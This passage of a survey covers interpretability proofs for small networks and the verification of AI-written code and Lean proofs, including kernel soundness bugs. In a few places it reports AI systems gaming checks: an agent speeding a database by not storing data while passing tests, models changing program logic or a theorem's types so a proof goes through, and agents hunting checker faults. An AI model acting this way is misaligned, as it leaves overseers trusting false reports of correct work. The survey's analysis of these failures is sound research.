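| Remove the ten combinations of neuron outputs that carry the five sines and cosines | 5.27 |

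Removing any one of the five frequencies also raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did not. The loss fell when the researchers kept only the parts their account described, so the rest was probably left over from memorising and slightly harmful.

These tests are strong evidence about what the neurons output, but they don't explain how the neurons produce it. The identities require multiplying cosines, whereas a neuron only adds up its inputs and applies a ReLU. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) offers an explanation for a simpler network of the same kind. Many neurons receive the same wave, shifted by a different amount for each neuron. Adding their outputs approximates an integral, much as adding thin strips approximates the area under a curve, and the integral has the form required for the final scores.

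The account also does not apply to every network that learns the task. Some networks with a different attention design learn what researchers call the "pizza" algorithm instead of the original "clock" algorithm.

Whether a network seems to have tidy parts can also depend on how the researcher looks at it. Earlier researchers reported that transformers trained to multiply modulo a prime used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) explains how such a network can turn multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 2 × 6 = 12 is divided by 7. A researcher who orders the numbers by these exponents rather than by size can see the same kind of clock as before.

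### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to turn convincing explanations of how a network works into proofs about its performance. A compact proof, in their sense, establishes a bound on a network's performance with less computation than running the network on every input would take.

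Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer with a single attention head, which combines information from different positions in the input. The head takes a weighted average of the information from the four positions, using weights that add up to 1, and the network turns this average into a score for each of the 64 possible answers. The last number also affects the scores slightly through a direct path. On average, the networks answer 99.92% of all inputs correctly.

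The researchers examined the weights and found that the head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies them to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4. For the input 10, 12, 9, 7, the 12 gets about 90% of the attention. For 12, 11, 11, 11, it still gets about 53%.

The proof that a network achieves a certain accuracy has two parts. The first is a theorem that a program, given any weights for the network, returns a number no higher than the network's true accuracy with those weights. The second is a record of running the program on the particular network. If the explanation behind the program does not fit the network, the program returns a low number, which is still a valid lower bound on the accuracy.

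A program that always returns 0 satisfies the theorem and is useless. At the other extreme, a program can run the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and return the exact accuracy. Gross and colleagues designed 102 programs in total. These are some of their results, averaged over the 151 networks:

| Method | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
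| Try inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Consider only two numbers at a time, with a correction | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same without the correction | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second method is about four million times cheaper than the first and loses less than five percentage points. It uses the fact that attention takes an average. Consider the input 5, 17, 40, 22 and some wrong answer, such as 39. Leaving aside small effects of position, 39 beats 40 only if

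A + g(5) + g(17)

is positive, where A is the contribution of the positions holding 40 and 22, and g(n) is the contribution of a position holding n. Suppose the program has already found that 39 loses for the inputs 5, 5, 40, 22 and 17, 17, 40, 22. Then A + 2g(5) and A + 2g(17) are both negative. Half their sum is A + g(5) + g(17), so this is negative too. The program can therefore skip the original input. It handles the effects of position by assuming the least favourable order.

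The methods that take less compute handle numbers two at a time instead of three. They add the worst case for one pair to the worst case for another, even if the two cases need different values of the number that the pairs share. Interval propagation had the same weakness when it gave network A an upper bound of 2 instead of 1.

The correction recovers some of the loss. Suppose the shared number y can be 0 or 1. One part of the calculation contributes 0 when y is 0 and 10 when y is 1, and the other does the reverse. The total is always 10, but the two separate minimums add up to 0. The correction first moves the second part's average for each y into the first part. The first part is then always 10 and the second always 0, so the minimums add up to the true total. In the real networks, the second part also depends weakly on something else. The correction relies on the researchers' knowledge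 of which quantities hardly vary. It doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

### Small errors that might add up

The best explanation of a network leaves out small irregularities in its weights, and in these transformers they are very small. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices. One simple pattern in the table, that larger numbers get more attention, is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. Ignoring all the other patterns would hardly change the network's answers.

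A proof still has to show this. Multiplying out the matrices and measuring what is left takes time that a compact proof is meant to save. It is faster to approximate each matrix separately and bound its error, but the proof must then allow for all the errors combining in the most harmful way. Gross and colleagues found that the resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and guaranteed almost nothing about accuracy. Multiplying the separate limits for AlexNet's layers had failed similarly.

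The obstacle is likely to get worse as networks grow. If each of four steps can raise a quantity by 10%, the worst case is an increase of 46%. With 100 steps, the worst case is nearly 14,000 times the original quantity, even if most of the errors cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues suspected that many networks have no short explanation of why the errors cancel. If they are right, a researcher could understand every pattern in such a network and still fail to prove anything useful about it.

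### Rival explanations of the same networks

Compact proofs can also help judge an explanation. Two groups had published incompatible accounts of how small networks combine rearrangements of a set of objects, a harder task related to modular addition. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both groups had missed and used it in a proof.

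Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the right answer's lead over every other answer in the idealised network, then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is 5 points and the differences can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer. Because of the symmetry in the explanation, running the idealised network on one input establishes its lead on all inputs.

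The researchers tried this on 100 networks trained on the 120 rearrangements of five objects, which form 14,400 pairs. The program took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every pair. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks. For most of the rest it guaranteed nothing, although their true accuracy was also essentially 100%. The researchers found that many of these networks lacked the structure that the explanation required. One of the older explanations gave a guarantee of 0% for every network.

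The original evidence for that older explanation came from changing parts of a network and observing the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on a network for which the explanation could not be right, and the results still supported it. An explanation can therefore pass such tests and be wrong, or at least badly incomplete. A poor guarantee does not prove an explanation wrong either, because the researchers may have turned a good explanation into a wasteful proof.

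### Features in a language model

All these proofs required people to study one kind of small network and write a program for it by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a method that could in principle work for any network. It starts with a crosscoder, a second network trained to represent the activity in several layers of the first as a combination of a few features. The proof then bounds, layer by layer, how far this representation can be from the real activity.

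Part of the error arises because features interact inside a neuron. If one feature contributes 3 to a neuron's input and another contributes −2, the neuron returns ReLU(3 − 2) = 1. Treating the features separately would give ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3. For each input, the recipe keeps only the largest feature in each neuron and counts the others as error.

The researchers tried this on a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories. On average, the largest feature accounted for only 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid interactions raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. After this training, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63% of what the crosscoder's full description of that layer achieved, up from 10%.

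So training can produce descriptions that are easier to reason about. The researchers also obtained a useful bound for a single layer of neurons, but the errors for the whole model were still too large for the proof to guarantee anything.

### Circuits that hold for a whole range of inputs

Some researchers use solvers to check claims about circuits. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) give a network and a proposed circuit the same input and use the solver α,β-CROWN to check whether their outputs can differ by more than a stated amount. A proof covers every image within some distance of a given one. In their experiments on image classifiers, circuits that had matched the network on sampled images could stop matching it after tiny changes to those images.

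Their algorithms then remove components one at a time for as long as the solver can prove that the circuit still matches. The result need not be the only circuit, or the smallest. Their example is a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It has six components:

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, otherwise 0 |
| v₆ | 0 |

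The output is 1 if an odd number of components are 1, and 0 otherwise. The paired components cancel, so the output always equals x₂. The component v₁ alone also gives x₂, and so do v₂ and v₄ together. These two circuits share no components, and both match the network on every input. Someone who removed one component at a time would find neither circuit. They could remove v₆, but removing any one of the other five would then break the match, although removing v₂ and v₃ together would not.

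A proof that a circuit's outputs match a network's doesn't show that the network computes them the same way. The difference matters to someone who wants to predict what the network will do outside the range the proof covers, but not to a programmer who only wants to replace the network with something simpler.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied similar reasoning to attention heads in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Earlier researchers had given two of its heads the same label because both focus on an earlier copy of the current word. Zhang and colleagues tested these two heads on 60 sentences with a repeated name. They tried to prove that each head's main focus would stay the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the words, much smaller than the change from one word to another. They could prove this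 for one head in all 60 sentences, but for the other in only one sentence.

The second head's focus may not have moved in the other 59 sentences, since a method can fail to prove something that is true. Also, before any changes, the first head focused on the expected word in all 60 sentences, but the second did so in only 36. Even so, two heads with the same label differed greatly in what anyone could rely on them to do.

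### A mechanism rebuilt for verification

The largest verified circuit among these studies belongs to a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) studied how this model chooses between a single and a double quotation mark when closing a quotation. To make proofs easier, he trained the model with simpler components than GPT-2's and then removed the steps that rescale the numbers between layers.

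Somani first looked for a circuit already in the model. One with 17 connections was correct on 511 of 512 new prompts. For closing square and curly brackets, an almost identical task, the only circuit that made no mistakes kept all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it explained very little.

Somani then rebuilt part of the model. He replaced two attention heads with short programs that choose positions in the text by fixed rules. At first he retrained the whole model. It recovered its accuracy, but its answers no longer depended on the programs, since removing both did not change them. The original model already had another way to do the task, since it still got 1,256 of 1,280 answers right with the two heads removed. In the final version he froze everything except the weights that read the programs' results, so that training could not create a new way around them.

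The resulting circuit has three connections. They lead from the words to the first layer of neurons, from there to one of the programs, and from the program to the scores for the two quotation marks. Somani verified four properties of this circuit for 1,280 listed prompts:

- It always chooses the right quotation mark.
- Changing irrelevant text does not affect the choice.
- Each connection is necessary for at least one prompt.
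- The choice stays the same if every number just before the final scores changes by up to 0.01.

Running the circuit on 1,280 prompts is enough to check the first property. The last property covers infinitely many changes, so it requires a proof. Each score is a weighted sum, so the proof only has to compare the top score's lead with the largest reduction the permitted changes could cause. Checking all four properties took 67 seconds.

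These results do not verify the original GPT-2, or even Somani's model before the changes. They apply only to the listed prompts, and Somani reports one outside the list for which the circuit fails. The proof only compares the scores of the two quotation marks, so it does not show that the model would print either one. Somani concluded that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify".

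### Weights written from a specification

A designer can assign jobs to a network's parts beforehand, as in network A, instead of recovering them after training. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) studied networks in which a short Python program sets every weight. A language model wrote the program from a description of the task, without examples or training.

The first 15 networks included one that validates card numbers, one that finds the day of the week for a date, and one that calculates shortest distances. The researchers proved 12 of the 15 exact for every input in a stated set. One of the 12 first needed a correction because the language model had supplied a wrong constant, which made the result for every date wrong by one day.

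The shortest-distance network shows how closely such a proof can follow Hoare's. It works on a map of points joined by roads whose lengths are whole numbers from 1 to 5. Each point stores a closeness, which starts at 4,096 for the starting point and 0 for all the others. In every round, each point subtracts the length of each of its roads from the closeness of the neighbour at the other end. It then keeps the largest of these values and its own closeness. The invariant is that after t rounds

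closeness = 4,096 − (shortest distance using at most t roads),

or 0 if this would be negative. A computer checks the update for all the permitted values of closeness, and induction extends the result to any number of rounds and any map.

The proof also shows where the network fails. Closeness cannot go below 0, so the network outputs 4,096 for every distance above 4,096. The researchers therefore predicted that, on a straight line of roads of length 5, the first wrong answer would be at the 820th road, where the true distance is 4,100. When they ran the network, its first wrong answer was at that road.

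They also dealt with rounding. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly. If a neuron adds whole-number terms whose absolute values total at most 2²⁴, the computer gets the exact answer in any order of addition. Most of these networks have weights that are small whole numbers or simple binary fractions, so an adapted version of this rule applies. Networks with other weights need a separate bound on the rounding error.

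In another test, fresh sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 wrote networks for 30 new specifications with randomly chosen details. The researchers proved 25 of the networks exact on the first attempt. The other five calculated taxes and were off by at most 11 cents at every whole-dollar income.

All 30 tasks have exact specifications, so ordinary code could do them more simply, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge. A written network is useful when the hardware runs only networks, or when someone needs a test case with a known answer. The method doesn't help with tasks such as recognising cats, which have no exact specification. But it confirms that the classical argument works for networks once we know what each part does, and that the difficulty comes from how training sets the weights.

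### Proofs, estimates and doubts

Researchers disagree about how far explanations of trained networks can go. Those who work on compact proofs expect better explanations to lead to better guarantees, and this has happened in small networks. Gross and colleagues found that among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be higher when the explanation fitted the network more closely. Wu and colleagues got guarantees where an older explanation had given none. But attempts to go from one layer to a whole language model have not yet succeeded, even for the small model that writes stories.

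The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, has proposed giving up certainty to get useful estimates. In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu described what they called heuristic arguments. To make such an argument, one treats quantities as independent until someone points out a relation between them, and then revises the estimate.

Network A shows the difference. Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and we want to know how often the output exceeds 1. Interval propagation proves only that the output is at most 2. Each neuron is active for half the inputs, so if the neurons were independent, both would be active a quarter of the time, and their sum would exceed 1 in half of those cases. This gives a first estimate of one input in eight. But the neurons receive x and −x, so they are never active together. Accounting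 for this lowers the estimate to zero.

This approach deals with errors that might add up. If a calculation contains 10,000 errors of size 1, each equally likely to be positive or negative, a proof has to allow for a total of 10,000, but if the errors are independent, the total will typically be about 100. Gross and colleagues suggested that estimates of this kind might get past the obstacle they had met.

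However, a heuristic argument can be badly wrong if it misses a relation. Suppose a network does something dangerous only when two features are both present, and each is present in one input in a million. Assuming independence gives a probability of one in a trillion. If the same rare phrase triggers both features, the true probability is one in a million. A developer worried about rare or deliberately hidden behaviour would most need to know about such relations. Christiano and his co-authors had no general method for producing reliable estimates and left finding one as an open problem.

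Sceptics doubt that large networks have complete and faithful explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), which aims to improve the field, lists several cases in which a plausible explanation turned out to be incomplete or wrong. It attributes slow progress partly to the lack of agreed standards for comparing explanations, and describes compact proofs as a promising standard. Better standards would not help if the network has no simple structure to describe. That may be why the bracket circuit needed all 144 heads, or Somani may have been looking at the wrong parts, as the earlier researchers were with modular multiplication. Nobody has a test that can distinguish between these two possibilities.

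Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network can also have hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection can detect, even in principle. This does not prevent people from understanding a particular network, just as the halting problem does not prevent them from understanding a particular program.

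## Code and proofs written by language models, 2021 to 2026

A language model is a trained network, so nobody can yet prove much about what it will write. But the programs it writes are ordinary code, so Hoare's rules apply to them as they do to programs written by people. The model can also write the proof, and relying on that proof requires little trust in the model.

### Proposing and checking

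Suppose a programmer asks a model for the division program, with the contract that, given x ≥ 0 and y > 0, the program must finish with x = r + y·q and 0 ≤ r < y. The model writes a loop, an invariant and a decreasing quantity, and a proof checker examines every step. If the proposed invariant were x = r + q, the checker would reject it, because a pass that subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q changes r + q unless y is 1. The model would then receive the error message and generate another attempt.

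An accepted proof is equally reliable whether the model reasoned its way to the right invariant, remembered it from a textbook or guessed. Wrong guesses only waste computing time. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, 200 attempts have about a 98% chance of producing a valid proof. With a fixed set of tests, however, making more attempts also makes the model more likely to produce a wrong program that passes.

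Faulty components fail their proofs and the language model rewrites them, so Dijkstra's worry that small chances of error add up in a program with many components does not apply here.

Lean and Rocq each have a kernel, a fairly small program that checks every step of a finished proof. Anyone who relies on the proof has to trust the kernel, but not the much larger tools that search for proofs. The other things they have to trust, including the specification and the model of the machine, are the same as for a proof that people wrote. For a Lean proof about SP1, a system used with the Ethereum blockchain, the Ethereum Foundation also counts the tools that translated the code into Lean among the things that must be trusted.

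The model must also be unable to change what the program does, since that can be easier than proving the program correct. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) therefore includes a component that stops the model from changing the program's logic while it adds invariants and other annotations.

### From single proofs to whole libraries

In 2021, when OpenAI released its code-writing model Codex, researchers mostly judged such models by running tests on their output. Progress on proofs came later. In January 2025, *From Informal to Formal* reported that ten language models produced a complete formal proof only 7.70% of the time. A few months later, *VerifyThisBench* asked models for the code, the specification and the proof together, and they generally did poorly. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Anthropic's Claude Code could complete many difficult proof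 steps but needed an expert to manage the project.

In January 2026, Banerjee and colleagues reported that Claude Sonnet 3.5, by then an old model, produced correct proofs for 86% of the programs in DafnyBench with their system, 16 percentage points more than without it. DafnyBench supplies the program and asks only for the missing annotations, so this score isn't comparable with the 7.70%. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a larger task, translating all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean and proving each translation correct. The models completed this for 97% of the statements without help.

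### Turning tests into theorems

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, published a much larger study, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Its authors include Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who had worked on compact proofs for small transformers, and Dino Distefano, who had worked on Infer. The team took its specifications from existing tests.

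A fuzz test feeds a program random inputs in the hope of making it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for many open-source libraries. Each test has an entry point, a short function that passes the input to the library. Here is a made-up example, with positions in the data numbered from 0:

```
function fuzz(data):
    if length(data) ≥ 4 and data[0..3] = "LEAF":
        version := data[4]
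```

This code fails only when the input is exactly the four bytes "LEAF", because data[4] then doesn't exist. A random four-byte input has about one chance in 4.3 billion of being "LEAF". Real fuzzers improve on random guessing by keeping inputs that reach new code and altering them, but they still try only some of the possible inputs.

To turn the test into a theorem, replace the random input by every input:

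{length(data) < 64 MB} fuzz(data) {the program exits normally}

The study limits inputs to 64 MB, and the number of possible inputs within that limit has more than 150 million digits. In the example, a proof that works backwards from data[4] requires the length to be at least 5, but the if-statement guarantees only that it is at least 4. The proof therefore fails at the fault, and changing the 4 to a 5 fixes both the program and the proof.

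According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved theorems that rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions for 239 fuzz-test entry points in 123 libraries. An assertion is a condition that programmers write into the code and expect always to hold. Nobody has to write a description of the library for these proofs, because the entry point already determines which code to run and what counts as a failure.

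The proofs are in Rocq and come to about 180 million lines, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proof for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction, and is three times as long as the original seL4 proof.

Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One bug caused libexpat, a library for reading XML files, to write past the end of a buffer when given certain inputs. Others were logic errors.

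### What the 239 proofs leave out

The proofs cover compiled code for RISC-V processors, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. But most phones and laptops use other processors and run different compiled versions of the same libraries. Any fault that Claude fixed in the source code is fixed in those versions too, but the proofs don't cover them.

OpenNET lists three sources of trouble that the study's model of the computer does not cover: programs that do several things at once, libraries linked while a program runs, and hardware faults. Each theorem also applies to only one entry point, and another program may call the same library in a way that the test never does.

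Freedom from crashes is also a weak specification, because an XML reader that ignored its input and exited at once would satisfy it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) deals with faults of this kind, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. These faults rarely cause the failures that automatic tools detect.

Claude proved more about two programs. It showed that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a widely used compression format, agrees with the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal account of how CPython, the standard Python interpreter, behaves. The proof does not show that this account matches CPython, so that had to be tested. The new interpreter and CPython agreed on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and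 the roughly 850 disagreements were all known special cases.

Two other groups published proofs about compiled code within three weeks. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86 processors, the type in most laptops and servers. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves security properties of the software library behind the messaging app Signal, compiled for the ARM processors that phones use. One of these properties, a much stronger kind of claim than freedom from crashes, is that stealing a user's current keys does not reveal earlier messages.

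### Functions that verify alone but not together

Most benchmarks of verified code have tested one function at a time. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* describes the main collections for Lean as selected single-function tasks with specifications written in advance. A model can do well on these without learning to write contracts that other functions can use.

Suppose a function called find returns the position of a value in a list, or −1 if the value isn't there. Another function, get, returns the element at a given position, with the precondition that the position is at least 0 and less than the length of the list. Both are easy to verify alone. A program that passes the result of find to get without checking it cannot be verified, because −1 violates the precondition. It can be verified if it first checks for −1, or if the value is known to be in the list and find's contract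 guarantees a valid position in that case. If a language model wrote the weaker contract "returns a number from −1 to the length of the list minus 1", its function and proof would both be correct, but a program that relied on the value being in the list instead of checking for −1 would still fail verification.

DafnyComp is a benchmark designed to expose such gaps. *Re:Form* (2025) describes how problems that a single function can solve were combined at random into chains in which one function uses another's result, and how Claude 4 assembled each chain into a program. The programs were then translated from Python into Dafny and revised until they verified. The specification of the whole program has to respect the limits of every function in the chain. If one function accepts only positive numbers and the function before it can return 0, the model has to restrict the chain's inputs to prevent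 this.

Random chains of parts test whether contracts fit together, but programmers usually choose parts that suit each other, which may make the contracts in real programs easier to guess. Real programs are also longer, and their parts share more data.

Contracts in ordinary language have a related problem. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) describes a system called NLForge, in which a model summarises each function in English and then uses the summaries to judge whether the program is free of memory errors. No proof checker is involved. The researchers compared this with asking the model about the whole program at once, on one set of 897 faulty programs and 814 sound ones:

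| Model | False alarms, whole program | False alarms, by function | Faults missed, whole program | Faults missed, by function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 153 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 307 | 183 | 4 | 25 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 63 | 137 | 44 | 31 |

Working function by function clearly helped only Claude. The other two models each made fewer mistakes of one kind and more of the other. When a summary leaves out a condition, every later step that relies on the summary starts from an incomplete description. A proof checker would catch the omission as soon as a caller needed the missing condition.

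The large proofs of late 2026 are better evidence about composition than any of these benchmarks. Nobody can prove something about 18,000 instructions without dividing the work and joining the pieces, and the language models did this hundreds of times. But experts had built the machine models and the surrounding tools, and had chosen what to prove. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (November 2026) still includes human supervision in its method for verifying large programs.

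### True theorems about the wrong thing

When a model writes the specification too, the checker can accept a proof that is worth nothing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example from a benchmark of translations into Lean. The benchmark contains a deliberate mistake: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. A model trained for such translations wrote

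for every natural number x, if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51.

This is true because no natural number x satisfies 3ˣ = 5. The original false claim was about a real number x, and the model turned it into a provable one by changing the type of x. Similarly, if no input can meet a precondition, every postcondition is provable.

Formal statements written by models often fail to mean what was intended. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original. In another study, model-written specifications for Rust programs left out assumptions about the input, allowed wrong outputs and ruled out correct ones. Other models asked to judge these specifications missed a quarter of the failures.

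A language model can also describe the wrong program. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a system that keeps data consistent across several computers by a published method called Raft. Claude produced essentially the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every automatic check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across the leading language models, such descriptions were almost always well formed but matched the behaviour of the real code only about 46% of the time.

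*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) uses ordinary test cases to detect weak postconditions. Suppose a model gives the absolute value function the postcondition y ≥ 0, and a test requires abs(−4) = 4. Running the test would not reveal the problem, because the code is correct and passes. But if the verifier has to prove the result from the contract alone, it fails because the postcondition is too weak and would also allow 7.

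When a description may not match the code, Tolmach and Klaus suggest running both on the same random inputs and comparing the results. Proving that they match is better still. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that the company proved properties of a model of its blockchain software before writing the software, and found a design fault that way. The company later proved that the finished C++ function was equivalent to the model.

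The most successful projects have mostly avoided writing new specifications. The October study used existing tests and a published standard. Theorem's translation project derived each specification from the code to be translated, as Leroy did for CompCert. A new program for a new purpose has no existing tests, standard or code from which to take a specification.

### The compression library lean-zip

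Early in 2026, ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib in Lean and proved it correct, in a project called lean-zip that Kim Morrison led. One of its main theorems is

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

for any data smaller than 1 gigabyte and any compression level. This guarantees that no data is lost. It would also hold for two functions that return their input unchanged and compress nothing, so lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format.

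*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a program that had been verified in Lean. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not know the code had been verified, and told the agent to look for faults. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with more than 105 million executions, and wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks. It found no memory errors in the verified code.

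It did find two faults elsewhere. The part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives had no theorems about it, and it used the size stated in an archive without checking it. A 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes could make the program run out of memory and crash.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the software that every compiled Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. If n is the largest 64-bit number, 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps round to 23. The runtime then tried to read an enormous amount of data into a tiny space. The binary search had the same mistake, but here it was in code that a verified program depends on. It affected every version of Lean 4 until then.

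Csmith's results for CompCert had the same pattern, with no faults in the verified passes and several in the code around them. Fuzzing lean-zip adds a check on the assumptions behind its proofs. It cannot show that the verified code has no faults, but the proofs already cover that.

### A false proof that the checker accepted

A fault in the kernel is more serious than one in the runtime, because the kernel checks the proofs. If it accepts a proof of one contradiction, it can accept a proof of any statement, including that a faulty program is correct.

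This happened to Lean twice in July 2026. In its release notes of 22 July, Lean (2026) credited Patrick Hulin, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding a fault that let a malicious program fool the kernel. Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean processes the proof. The malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where simpler ways to cheat already existed, so the fault mattered little in practice.

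Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The kernel had skipped a check on certain definitions of data types that are nested inside others. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* recounts that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and that Lean's developers had a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

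This fault also defeated comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest. According to the notes from Lean (2026), nanoda, a separately written checker, did not have this fault. But nanoda had a different one, since repaired, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both faults.

Two independent checkers protect well against accidental errors. An error with a one in 1,000 chance of getting past each checker would have a one in a million chance of getting past both. These odds don't apply to an AI agent that makes thousands of attempts and succeeds whenever both checkers accept. Such an agent is in effect searching for faults in the checkers as well as for proofs, and it needs only one combination of faults that lets a false proof past both.

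The damage from a kernel fault can be repaired, however. Once the developers have fixed the fault, anyone can run old proofs through the new kernel, which will reject only those that relied on the fault.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, September 2026) showed that a false proof can appear to pass even when the kernel is sound. It exploited a bug in how Lean extracts substrings to make Lean 4.33.1 mark a few lines of nonsense as a correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's genuine Lean proof of the theorem has 13 million lines.

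### Tests for a proof that an AI wrote

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, many with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, sets out questions to ask before relying on such code. The same questions apply equally to proofs about programs.

The statement in Lean may not match the claim in words. The blog gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this version, so the mistake would soon be found. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it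 did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had checked the code might assume so.

Reading a theorem's statement can take a lot of work. An AI system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and one blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

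A user should also check that the code compiles on another machine. The blog's author ran Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, an isolated environment, in case the code did something harmful. The run ran out of memory, and compiling the proof took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean also allows a proof to leave a gap marked "sorry" or add its own axioms, so a user should ask Lean to list everything the theorem assumes. After the events of July, running the proof through a second checker is also sensible.

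### Who reads what

Supporters of AI-written proofs expect them to replace much of the line-by-line review of code. In an article about verifying programs for Ethereum, zkSecurity shows a specification for an addition instruction followed by about 20 lines of proof. People still have to read the specification, but the proof only has to pass the check by Lean's kernel. The article's author suspects that reading Lean proofs is becoming an obsolete skill.

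The Signal proof has about 6.5 million lines but depends on only about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, so a reviewer can ignore more than 99% of the text. Human reviewers are also less reliable than a kernel. Basili and Selby's code readers found only about half of the faults in programs of a few hundred lines.

Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, adds that proofs could speed up programming. An agent could rewrite lean-zip's compressor in any way that makes it faster. As long as the theorem about decompression can still be proved, nobody has to inspect the new code to know that it can't lose data.

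Critics accept most of this but doubt that the remaining reading will get done. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but says that people mean many different things by "formally verified" and that systems labeled this way still have bugs. A reviewer of the Signal proof must trust 26,000 lines, more than the 20,000 lines of proof that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought nobody would read. A processor description can be reused and tested against real chips, so reviewers need not reread that part for every program. Someone who knows what each new program is for must still read its specification.

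Lorica describes an AI agent assigned to make a database faster. The agent made it six times faster by stopping it from storing data, and the modified database passed every test. A proof would have prevented this only if the specification had required the database to store the data it received.
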